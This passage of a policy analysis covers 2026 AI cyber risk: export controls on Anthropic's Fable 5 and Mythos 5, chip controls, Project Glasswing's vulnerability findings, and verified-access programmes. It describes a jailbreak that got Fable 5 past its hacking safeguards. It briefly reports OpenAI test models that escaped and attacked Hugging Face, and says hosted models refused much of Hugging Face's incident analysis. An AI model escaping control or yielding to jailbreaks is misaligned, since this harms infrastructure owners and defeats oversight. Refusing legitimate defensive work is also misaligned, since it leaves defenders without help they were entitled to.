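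OpenAI took a different approach with gpt-oss and tested the worst case. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace and colleagues (2025) trained the larger gpt-oss model to be as capable as they could make it at biological threats and hacking. It was still less capable than OpenAI's hosted model o3, which was itself below the company's threshold for high risk in both areas. Compared with existing open-weight models, it added slightly to the capabilities available in biology and was no more capable than the best of them at hacking. OpenAI released gpt-oss partly because of these results.

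This is a much better test than asking an unmodified model dangerous questions and counting the refusals, because it accounts for somebody removing the safeguards. It can't cover training methods that nobody has invented yet, and OpenAI's researchers may have missed something that a determined group with more time would find. Comparing new models with existing open models also lets the danger build up. If each new model is allowed to be 10% more dangerous than the last, ten releases can each pass the test and together raise the danger to about 2.6 times its original level. A fixed threshold, like the one OpenAI also applied, avoids this build-up.

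Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while selected security partners tested the model, then published them under a licence that lets anyone use and modify it. Two weeks is enough to find some faults in the safeguards, but it gives the owners of vulnerable systems very little time to fix those systems. The delay is also much shorter than the four to seven months by which open models trail the frontier.

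## United States export controls on AI chips and on Claude Mythos 5

The US government has used Commerce Department export licences to preserve its companies' lead over foreign AI developers. Since 2022 it has restricted sales of AI chips, which slows developers who are trying to catch up. In June 2026 it also restricted two of Anthropic's hosted models so that foreigners could not use the most capable American AI directly.

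### The order of 12 June 2026

Anthropic released two versions of the same model on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 went to the general public with strong safeguards against hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to vetted organisations working on cyber defence, as Mythos Preview had in April.

Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, then found a *jailbreak* for Fable 5, a way of wording requests that gets past a model's safeguards. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials on 11 June during a call about something else. According to Anthropic's account in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), officials called the company at 1 p.m. the next day and gave it 90 minutes to take both models down. A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived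 at 5:21 p.m., and users lost access by about 10 p.m.

The letter was an "is informed" notice, which the department uses to tell one company privately that it now needs a licence for a particular export. The requirement applies immediately, without the public consultation usual for a new regulation. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, the department had used such notices fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese buyers. This one covered every country and every "foreign person" (anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident), including some of Anthropic's own staff. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reports that Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary.

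Anthropic switched the models off for everyone because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. Login checks would not have been enough. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* points out that customers had built the models into their own software, so a foreign employee of an American company could be using a model indirectly.

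The order shows how tightly a government can control a hosted model. It took less than five hours to withdraw one available to hundreds of millions of people. But the order was very imprecise, since it cut off every American along with every foreigner.

### The government's case and Anthropic's

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said that a partner trusted by both sides had broken through the safeguards separating Fable 5 from Mythos's unrestricted hacking abilities. Sacks said the administration asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Amodei declined (Tom's Hardware, *Trump adviser David Sacks says Anthropic refused to fix Fable 5 jailbreak*). A White House official quoted in IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* called the controls "a last resort after begging them for hours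 to work with us". Officials told Axios that they had left other companies' models unrestricted because none was as capable as Mythos.

The government has a reasonable argument for acting before the facts are settled. If a jailbreak gave the public Mythos's hacking abilities, waiting two weeks for a careful evaluation could be disastrous. *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, by the export lawyer Loveless, describes a fast, sweeping suspension as the conservative choice, because the government can stop the export first and judge the technical merits later.

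Anthropic disputed both the alleged danger and the claim that it had refused to fix the problem. A source close to the company told Fox Business that Anthropic had received no details in the first call and had never refused to fix anything (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes the jailbreak as essentially asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws.

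Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company later tested other models on the same material, and that several less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit one of the flaws, and every model tested could do the same, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5. Katie Moussouris, a security specialist who read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request, told Axios that the researchers had asked questions any defender would ask.

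Anthropic's account is better documented than the government's, because Anthropic named the models it tested and the government published no tests. But Anthropic was judging its own product, and its results show only what this jailbreak exposed, so they don't rule out a better jailbreak that would expose more.

The jailbreak also explains only the part of the order covering Fable 5, whose safeguards it bypassed. The users of Mythos 5 were vetted organisations that already had a less restricted model. The government may have been worried about who those organisations were. Herrera and Nolan, citing The Washington Post, report that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. Anthropic had recently widened access to Mythos, including to a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of having ties to China.

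On 18 June four members of the House of Representatives, two from each party, asked Lutnick to explain the decision. In the letter from Rep. Liccardo's office, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), they rightly asked, among other questions, whether unrestricted models, including open-weight ones, had the same capability. Such models seem to have had the capability in Amazon's report. They did not have the full abilities of Mythos 5, since AISI found no open-weight model that matched those abilities until December.

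### What changed by 30 June

On 26 June Lutnick let a list of approved organisations use Mythos 5 again. The permission also covered their foreign employees and Anthropic's (Axios, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026). Four days later he withdrew the remaining controls, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

In the meantime Anthropic had trained a new classifier, an automatic filter that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. Anthropic says that CAISI, the American government's testing centre, examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. The company also promised to look for security risks and fix them, work with the government on standards for releasing models, and report malicious activity. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) notes that the government kept the right to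 reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Lutnick's letter of 30 June did not define criteria for doing so or promise Anthropic a hearing or an appeal.

The new filter probably did little to hinder attackers, because blocked requests go to Claude Opus 4.8, which Anthropic had found could identify the same flaws. The filter also blocks harmless coding and debugging requests more often. Anthropic's promise to give officials earlier access to future models and their safeguards seems more useful, because it could let them find problems before a model's public release.

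The shutdown also hindered cyber defenders. Nearly 150 security leaders signed an open letter against it, according to *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (Axios, 2026). Alex Stamos, who organised the letter, said the government had set a precedent "that American models can't do defensive security research".

Foreign customers learned that Washington could cut them off overnight. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) argue in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* that this risk pushes those customers towards Chinese open-weight models. They present Z.ai's release of GLM-5.2 the next day as a response to the order. Z.ai can't have built a model in a day, so the order could have affected only the release's timing and marketing. Their broader argument is more plausible, since companies that depend on a hosted model now have a reason to keep an alternative ready, but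 nobody has measured how many have switched.

The order lasted 18 days. Even if it had stayed in force, it could have kept this level of hacking ability from foreign users for only about five months, until Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro. Jessica Ji and Andrew Lohn of CSET were therefore right to write in CyberScoop's *Why blocking AI models won't stop the cyber threats they create* (2026) that such controls can only be temporary. Five months could still have helped defenders, but the order took Mythos 5 away from them too.

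### Whether using a hosted model is an export

Export law has long covered information as well as goods. If an American company shows controlled blueprints to a foreign engineer in California, the law treats this as an export to the engineer's home country, called a *deemed export*. A deemed export occurs only if the company *releases* technology or source code to a foreigner. The June order rested on the assumption that letting someone use a model counts as such a release.

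The department had previously taken the opposite view of cloud software. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which the department concluded that remote use is not an export if the customer receives no underlying technology or source code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* applies the same reasoning to Fable 5, whose users receive answers to their prompts but not the model's weights. In January 2026 the House also passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which would probably have been unnecessary if the department already had that power.

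The government could reply that a user can extract a model's abilities without seeing its weights. In *distillation*, a developer sends a strong model a huge number of questions and trains another model on the answers. Harvard Law Review expects the department to argue that distillation makes access equivalent to release, but doubts that the argument would succeed. The regulations on deemed exports exclude object code, the version of a program that a computer runs, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

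A better argument for the government is that some of the model's answers could themselves count as controlled technology. The regulations define technology to include information necessary to develop or use certain controlled items. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) suggests that this definition arguably covers some of a model's outputs, such as those that would help a foreign adversary carry out a cyberattack. However, this argument would justify blocking all foreign use only if Anthropic's filters could not be trusted to stop such outputs, and the two sides disagreed about whether they could.

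The order's geographical scope was another weak point. One provision Lutnick cited concerns military intelligence in particular countries, including China and Russia, but the order applied equally to a programmer in Canada. Mayer Brown thinks the models' reported abilities give some factual support to fears about foreign military intelligence, but finds no precedent for a worldwide ban on that basis.

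No court settled the matter. Legion LegalTech, a company with Canadian developers, sued on 23 June but dropped the case after access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. Controls on the weights would have a stronger legal basis, because giving someone the weights transfers the technology itself. Rozenshtein points out that such controls would not affect ordinary users of a hosted model, who never receive the weights. They would mainly affect Anthropic's foreign employees.

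### What the chip controls restrict

Export law suits chips much better than hosted models because chips are physical goods that must be shipped. Since October 2022, American companies have needed a licence to sell the most powerful AI chips to China. The rules also cover foreign-made chips that use American technology, as the Compute Law Blog explains. According to American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips*, the United States has worked with the Netherlands and Japan to restrict exports of the machines that make advanced chips, so that China cannot easily produce its own.

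As with supercomputers, officials had trouble choosing what to measure. The first rule covered chips that were both fast and able to exchange data quickly with other chips. Nvidia responded with the A800, which calculated as fast as its restricted A100 but had slower connections. In October 2023 the government dropped the test for connections and adopted a limit of 4,800 on *total processing performance*:

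performance = trillions of operations per second × length of the numbers in bits

The A100 can do 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which gives it a score of 312 × 16 = 4,992. The A800 has the same score, so the new rule covered both.

*The Open Weight Paradox* recounts that the Trump administration loosened the controls in December 2025, when it decided to allow sales of Nvidia's H200 to China in return for a 25% fee. The H200 scores about 15,800, more than three times the limit. Graylin and Rosenwasser report that Beijing then discouraged its developers from buying the chip, to steer demand towards Chinese ones. China's shortage of advanced chips is therefore partly its own choice, which makes it harder to isolate the effect of the American controls.

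### Smuggling, overseas data centres and distillation

Some chips reach China illegally through other countries. According to Smart AI Trends (2026), prosecutors in March 2026 charged a co-founder of an IT company with directing $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia-powered servers to China through an intermediary in Southeast Asia. If the charge is correct, a large amount of hardware evaded the controls, though the case also shows that the authorities can detect such schemes.

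A Chinese company can also rent chips in an overseas data centre and use them over the internet, without importing anything. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Because the licence is for the chip, the rule seems to avoid the question that complicated the June order, which was whether remote use is itself an export. It also puts the burden on data-centre operators, who are much easier to find than the people using their computers. Enforcement will depend on whether operators can identify their real customers, since a Chinese developer could rent through a company registered elsewhere.

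Distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs, lets developers work around a shortage of chips because it requires less computing. Anthropic has repeatedly warned that Chinese developers such as DeepSeek distil its models. Chip controls can't prevent this, but the provider of a hosted model can look for suspicious patterns of questions and close the accounts that send them. Distillation is more useful for catching up than for taking the lead, since it requires a stronger model to copy.

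### How much delay the controls cause

The most direct evidence that the chip controls matter comes from Moonshot, the developer of Kimi K3. According to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), the company expects the gap between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses all access to overseas data centres.

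A simple calculation shows what that could mean for the lag between open and closed models. Suppose each new open-weight model matches a closed model that came out *L* months earlier, and that the next open-weight model arrives *g* months later. The lag grows from *L* to *L* + *g* between releases, so its average is

average lag = L + g/2

If L is four months, doubling g from six months to twelve raises the average from seven months to ten. The benefit would be smaller if another developer released a good model in between, and larger if a chip shortage also made each new model weaker. Moonshot's forecast is also for a complete loss of access, which the November rule may not cause.

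The strongest evidence against the controls is Chinese developers' success despite them. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) says that the controls do limit Chinese companies' computing power, but that the companies have adapted with more efficient methods. Graylin and Rosenwasser argue that the controls may even have accelerated China's progress by forcing it to build cheaper, self-sufficient AI. They note that Chinese open-weight models rose from under 2% of traffic on OpenRouter, a service that connects users to many models, in late 2024 to about 61% of usage among the top models in 2026.

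Neither argument shows that the controls had no effect. The gap might have narrowed faster if Chinese companies had been able to buy all the chips they wanted. The OpenRouter figures measure popularity, which depends heavily on price, so a cheap model can attract a lot of traffic even if it is less capable than the best ones. *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition* (Wessner, 2026) concludes that controls can delay China's progress but cannot secure a lasting American lead, which fits the evidence better.

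### Where a control can still work

Chip controls affect models that developers have not yet trained. They do not remove copies of Kimi K3 that people have already downloaded, although a chip shortage can limit how many people run such a large model. The lawyer Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work after developers lose control of published weights, but only at the right chokepoints. The table compares the points where a government could act.

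| Point of control | What a control can slow or stop | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Chipmaking machines | Foreign production of advanced chips | China can develop its own over time |
| Chips | Training new models and running large ones | Smuggling and more efficient methods |
| Rented computing | Training on chips abroad | Customers can hide who they are |
| Private weights | Transfer of a complete model | Theft, or an equal model from elsewhere |
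| Hosted models | Direct use and some distillation | Substitutes, and harm to legitimate users |
| Published weights | New official downloads | Existing copies remain usable |

The decision to publish weights is another possible chokepoint, but for the leading open-weight models it is made mostly in China. Uren (2026), in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, reported in July that Beijing was apparently considering export restrictions on Chinese AI, including open-weight models. Such restrictions could stop a release before anyone else had a copy, which American chip controls cannot do directly. Moonshot and Z.ai still kept publishing strong models in the following months.

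Chip controls assume that computing power is scarce and that developers need it. On 4 December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, cast some doubt on this in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, writing that better algorithms, rather than more computing power, had accounted for most of the recent growth in what models can do. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train.

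A company with smuggled or rented chips could carry out a training run of 10²⁶ operations. An H200 does about 10¹⁵ operations per second on 16-bit numbers. If a developer achieves 40% of that speed in practice, the run takes about 32,000 chips for 90 days. At $400,000 for an eight-chip server, the $2.5 billion in the smuggling case would buy 50,000 chips. A single scheme of that size could therefore supply enough chips for a frontier training run, if they all went to one developer.

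Kaplan's figures also show how quickly a fixed threshold can become outdated. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have controlled exports of the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The Trump administration abandoned the rule that May. If the rule had stayed in place, it would not have covered most of the Claude models released in 2026.

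But algorithms do not make computing power irrelevant. Suppose two developers have the same algorithms, and one has *k* times less computing power. If algorithmic progress cuts the computing needed for a given result sixfold each year, as Ho and colleagues estimated, the poorer developer reaches the same result after a delay of

t = ln k / ln 6 years

Having half the computing power means a delay of about five months, and having a tenth means about 15 months. Faster algorithmic progress shortens the delay caused by a given chip shortage, so the controls have to maintain a large difference in computing power to cause a long delay.

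The formula probably understates the disadvantage, because researchers also need computing power to discover better algorithms. They test many ideas that fail, and each test uses chips. Kaplan called computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. A Chinese developer might find enough chips for one final training run but not for the experiments that would show how to make that run worthwhile. It could use published methods or distil an American model, but it would then depend on work that others had done first.

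## Giving defenders first access: Project Glasswing

In April 2026, Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public and gave it to about 50 organisations so that they could fix their software before attackers had a comparable model. This programme, Project Glasswing, is the most direct test so far of whether restricting access gives defenders more time and whether they use it. Some large companies repaired their own code quickly. But in open-source software, which anyone may use and volunteers often maintain, AI models found flaws much faster than people could check and fix them.

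### The plan of April 2026

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) named eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic also opened the model to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It promised participants up to $100 million in usage credits and donated $4 million to open-source security groups. It had no plans for a general release.

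The company said Mythos Preview had already found thousands of serious software flaws unknown to the developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, was 27 years old. Another, in the video software FFmpeg, was in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times.

Choosing a few dozen organisations makes sense if they maintain software that many others use. When Microsoft fixes a flaw in Windows, it also protects hospitals outside Glasswing. But a hospital may also have a badly configured network, which only its own staff can repair. In June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including some in power, water and healthcare. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers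 would probably need the most advanced tools. Many had already asked for access, and Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reported that organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for it.

A head start helps only if defenders deploy their protection before attackers find a substitute. Commey's model of release includes this condition. In June, Anthropic expected many other AI companies to have similar models within six to twelve months. GLM-5.3, an open-weight model that could build complete exploits, came out in August, so the first members of Project Glasswing had a head start of between four and five months.

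### From a suspected flaw to an installed patch

A flaw in open-source software has to go through several hands before anyone is safer.

1. The model reads a program's code and produces *candidates*. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines these as every distinct crash or hypothesis about a flaw, before anyone has checked it.
2. A reviewer, usually at one of six outside security firms, tries to reproduce the problem and rates how serious it is.
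3. The reviewer writes a private report to the project's *maintainers*, the people who look after its code.
4. The maintainers decide whether the problem needs fixing, then write, test and release a patch.
5. Users install the patch. Companies often test it first, and some devices never receive it.
6. Anthropic publishes the details, normally 90 days after the discovery, or about 45 days after the patch if that comes earlier.

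Anthropic sometimes skips the second step and sends unchecked findings straight to maintainers, mostly when they ask for them.

The waiting periods give users time to update before attackers can read about the flaw. They protect people less now that models such as GLM-5.3 can turn a public patch into a working attack. The fifth step has therefore become more urgent, but Anthropic's figures stop at the fourth, and nobody has published how many users installed these patches.

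A company that owns its software can do most of this in-house. It doesn't have to persuade a stranger that the flaw is real, and it can often send the update to its users automatically.

### The results of 22 May

Six weeks into the programme, Anthropic published an update, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026). Together, the partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws in their software. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of the world's web traffic, had found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Mozilla had found 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Claude Opus 4.6. The latest release from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained more than five times as many patches as usual. Anthropic did not give the total number of flaws the partners had fixed.

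Anthropic had also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects itself and found 23,019 candidate flaws, 6,202 of which the model rated serious. Reviewers had checked 1,752 of the serious ones and found that 1,587 (90.6%) were real, though only 1,094 (62.4%) were as serious as the model had rated them. Anthropic estimated that maintainers had received reports of 530 serious flaws and patched 75. Another 827 confirmed flaws had yet to be reported. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), a post to an open-source security mailing list, relays totals of 1,596 flaws reported and 97 patched across all severities.

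In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier (2026) wrote that almost none of the flaws had a patch, that Anthropic was withholding the details, and that Mythos was no better than other models at finding flaws. His first complaint was premature, because most of the reports were still inside the 90-day window. The second has some merit, although publishing details of unpatched flaws would have helped attackers.

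Another of Anthropic's figures partly supports the third. In the same update, the company reported that customers of Claude Security, its code-scanning product, had used Claude Opus 4.7, a model on general sale, to patch over 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks. Anthropic explained that these customers were fixing their own code, while open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers. Much defensive work evidently didn't need the restricted model. But the comparison doesn't account for how serious the 2,100 vulnerabilities were, and Anthropic says that public models miss the most sophisticated flaws.

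### How the denominator changes the verdict

By November, Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a company that sells data on software flaws, was a prominent critic of the programme. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) compared 37,966 findings with the 217 that Anthropic's public ledger marked as fixed. Garrity thought this looked like "a staggering failure".

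Both numbers are correct, but they come from opposite ends of the process. Anthropic's (2026) dashboard, updated on 2 November, shows the stages in between. Outside firms had reviewed 6,376 of the 37,966 candidates and confirmed 6,009. Maintainers in 680 projects had received 5,087 reports, including 3,225 that came directly from Anthropic and might include false alarms. They had released patches for 629. In *Glasswing*, a German commentary on VulnCheck's post, Cornelißen (2026) objected that Garrity had used the ledger's 217 instead of the dashboard's 629, and that neither figure includes the fixes that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco quietly make to their own software.

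| Share | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates that the ledger marks as fixed | 217 ÷ 37,966 | 0.6% |
| Candidates with a released patch | 629 ÷ 37,966 | 1.7% |
| Reported flaws with a released patch | 629 ÷ 5,087 | 12.4% |
| Serious reported flaws patched by 22 May | 75 ÷ 530 | 14.2% |

Maintainers can't fix flaws that nobody has reported to them, so 12.4% is the fairer measure of their work. But it overstates how well the programme protects users, because an attacker with an equally good model can find the unreported flaws too. A measure of the defenders' head start should compare patches with all the real flaws such an attacker could find. Nobody knows how many there are, but if half of the 37,966 candidates were real and distinct, 629 patches would cover about 3.3% of them.

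The firms reviewed only 17% of the candidate findings, starting with those that seemed most serious, and 94.2% of the reviewed findings proved valid. The rate could be different for the rest. Anthropic also counts a finding as valid if it duplicates a known bug or if the maintainer is unlikely to fix it.

VulnCheck's claim that repairs had stalled is weaker. Garrity counted 15 new fixes between September and November. But in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026), he had quoted the dashboard's earlier total of 421 patches, and by that measure maintainers had released 208 more in about two months. He also treated a jump in duplicates, from 2 to 1,670, as a sign that other people were finding the bugs while Anthropic delayed reporting them. That does happen, and Garrity had found 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic's report arrived.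 However, Anthropic's ledger uses "duplicate" for a finding that matches another of Anthropic's own, so the jump mostly reflects poor bookkeeping.

Garrity also found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 published vulnerabilities he could attribute to Anthropic, and took this as a sign that the danger was exaggerated. He may be right, but the figure would be just as low if defenders had patched the flaws in time, so it can't be used to tell whether the programme was pointless or successful.

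The missing information about how many flaws partners have patched matters more than any of this. If partners had fixed half of the 10,000 serious flaws they had found by May, their fixes would be about eight times the number of patches on the dashboard. Anthropic could answer much of the criticism by publishing how many of these flaws have patches, without naming the companies or the bugs.

### Volunteer maintainers and Gold Eagle

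In May, several maintainers told Anthropic that they were badly overstretched, and some asked it to report flaws more slowly. They were already dealing with a large number of poor bug reports that other people had produced with AI. Anthropic's reports were better than most of those, but each still took time to read. According to Garrity, among the findings that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical, while the maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%.

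Daniel Stenberg maintains curl, a data transfer program built into many other products. He reported in May that, after hours of checking, only one of five "confirmed" Mythos findings was a vulnerability, and a minor one. By November he had received 45 reports from Anthropic. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that of the 34 he had analysed, 19 were not vulnerabilities and six were of low severity. The share that were vulnerabilities, 44%, is far below Anthropic's 94.2%. Curl is weak evidence about the other 679 projects, and outsiders have examined its code more thoroughly than most. Still, the maintainer knows best which parts of the code an attacker can reach.

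On 8 October Anthropic launched a scanner that maintainers can request for their own projects. By then Anthropic had found over 29,000 candidate bugs and manually reviewed about 6,000 of them. It had also sent nearly 5,000 unverified reports directly to maintainers who had asked for all findings. Three weeks later, its dashboard showed only 3,225 direct reports. Anthropic explained that it had stopped counting duplicates and some withdrawn findings, which suggests that volunteer maintainers had received well over a thousand reports of bugs already on their lists.

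Between 22 May and 2 November, maintainers released about 23 patches a week for flaws found through the programme, 532 in total, while the models added about 640 candidate flaws a week. At that rate, maintainers would need almost four years to clear the 4,458 open reports, if all of them need a patch.

The strain has begun to limit private reporting of flaws. Cornelißen notes that since 26 October curl has accepted reports of low and medium severity only as public posts, because of what the project called an "avalanche" of reports from all sources. Anyone can now read about those flaws before they are fixed.

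Anthropic's main response has been to offer more AI. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced $35 million in credits for groups that help open-source projects. The credits can pay for a model to check findings and draft patches, which should save some work, but not for a volunteer to take a week off from another job. Cornelißen, who runs a much smaller AI-assisted search for flaws, reports that maintainers have fixed 80% of its 120 findings, and he attributes this to checking each one before sending it. He has an interest in that conclusion too, but it fits the rest of the evidence.

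The US government has tried to organise the flow of reports. On 2 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Treasury to work with AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure to set up a clearinghouse for software flaws. The White House (2026) launched it in July as Gold Eagle. It collects reports from different industries, coordinates their verification, decides which flaws are most urgent, and passes on advice about fixing them.

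Gold Eagle may be most useful for reducing duplicate scanning. If a hundred companies run similar models over the same open-source library, its maintainer could receive the same bug a hundred times. A clearinghouse could send it once, ideally with a tested patch. But participation is voluntary, as K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026) explains, and when Gold Eagle began, the main legal protections for companies that share such information were due to expire on 30 September. GovCIO Media's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense* reports that its success depends on whether companies trust it enough to contribute.

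They have some reason to hesitate. A central collection of unpatched flaws would be a tempting target, much as the Clipper chip's database of keys would have been. Inside Privacy's *White House Launches Gold Eagle AI Cybersecurity Clearinghouse* reports that the order also had the Treasury consult the NSA, whose work includes breaking into foreign systems. The White House's launch announcement gave no figures on flaws received or repaired, so Gold Eagle isn't yet evidence that defenders used the time.

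### The intrusion at Hugging Face

Project Glasswing gave selected defenders more capability than the public had. In July 2026, by contrast, the models Hugging Face tried to use against an intruder refused to help.

The attack by OpenAI's escaped test models lasted from 9 to 13 July. Hugging Face detected the intrusion with the help of its own AI-based monitoring and announced it on 16 July, when it did not yet know who was responsible. OpenAI identified its own models as the attackers five days later.

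Hugging Face wanted AI to help analyze a record of more than 17,000 actions by the intruder. It first tried Anthropic's Opus and Fable models, which refused much of the work, according to *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026). The company then ran GLM-5.2 on its own hardware and finished the analysis in hours, when it would usually take days.

The programmer Simon Willison thought the incident was the strongest argument yet that unequal access to models harms security (Willison (2026)). It does show that restrictions can hinder defenders. A filter that relies on content alone will always have trouble with incident response, because a record of an attack looks like an attack. The defender also met the restriction during an emergency, and a company without suitable hardware or staff might not have had an alternative ready.

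The incident doesn't support some of the broader conclusions drawn from it. Hugging Face wrote that the attacker "was bound by no usage policy" before anyone knew that the attacker was a developer's own experiment. Such an experiment is weak evidence about whether filters stop criminals. Hugging Face also contained and understood the attack despite the refusals. The known harm from the refusals was some lost time.

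GLM-5.2 was several months behind the best closed models at hacking, yet it was good enough to analyse the logs. This is a good argument for letting defenders have open-weight models, but it does little to show that they need the newest and most dangerous capability to respond to an incident. They may still need that capability to find flaws before an attacker does.

Using the local model also meant that Hugging Face didn't have to send the stolen credentials in the logs outside its own systems. A hosted model can't offer quite the same protection, even if it doesn't refuse the request.

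### Verified access for security professionals

If a filter can't tell a defender from an attacker, the obvious remedy is to check who the user is beforehand. OpenAI already had a programme for this, Trusted Access for Cyber, but Hugging Face joined it only after the attack. In April OpenAI had added higher levels of verification that gave users more powerful abilities, while Anthropic was still limiting Mythos Preview to its small group (Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026)). OpenAI's approach reaches more defenders but also gives impostors more chances to get in.

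Anthropic moved towards the same approach during the year. In August it began offering the results of Mythos 5 without direct access to the model. Claude Security customers can have Mythos 5 scan their code and receive a list of flaws and suggested patches, but they can't ask the model to write an attack. This is a sensible compromise for routine repairs, but attackers can also use a list of flaws, so the provider still has to know its customers.

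On 6 October the company opened three levels of access to its less restricted models. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out the terms.

| Level | Permitted work | Who can apply | Limit on users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to incidents, analysing malware, checking suspected flaws | Organisations and individuals | None by default | Two days |
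| Red Team Access | Authorised break-ins to test security, writing exploits | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks, but currently longer |
| Specialized Access | Authorised tests of systems such as power grids | Organisations | 25 | None |

Open-source maintainers can apply for the first level on their own, with a passport or similar document and possibly a live selfie. Red teams, who attack systems with the owner's permission, must also provide evidence such as professional certificates or past work. The US government helps review applications for the highest level.

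Defense Access covers incident response, which is the work Hugging Face needed to do. The company would have had to enrol in advance, because a two-day wait for approval would have used up half of the four-day attack. Even for approved users, the filters may block permitted work. Most must also let Anthropic retain their data, which would have been awkward with logs full of credentials. Anthropic can withdraw access whenever it sees a breach of its policies, and a government can cut off everyone, as the June order did to vetted defenders and other customers alike. Hugging Face's advice to keep a capable model ready on one's own hardware therefore remains sound even for companies that pass the checks.

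On 30 November Anthropic extended the public's wait for its newest models. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, announced that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, writes that the pause is meant to let safety and security measures keep up with development. The company had also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks.

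The pause applies to general release, and the verification programme covers new models as they appear, so vetted defenders could again get a model before the public does. They would have a head start only over people who depend on Anthropic, since the pause binds no other developer. The head start would also do little for open-source software unless checking and patching speed up. In a three-month pause, maintainers working at the rate of the previous five months would patch about 300 of the 4,458 flaws already reported to them.

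## Prevention and defence compared

In Project Glasswing, Anthropic combined prevention with defence by keeping a model from most people while letting a few organisations use it to repair software. Most writers on AI policy accept some of each but disagree about which deserves more money and political effort. Schneier puts defence first because he thinks equivalent models are already available and nobody can recall them. Others start from different premises, and the right balance also depends on whether the threat is a computer worm or a virus that infects people.

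### The case for keeping dangerous models from rogue actors

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) make the most detailed case for prevention in *Superintelligence Strategy*. They point out that governments have long kept enriched uranium, the ingredients of chemical weapons and dangerous pathogens away from terrorists. They want governments to do the same with AI, and propose measures for chips, model weights and hosted models.

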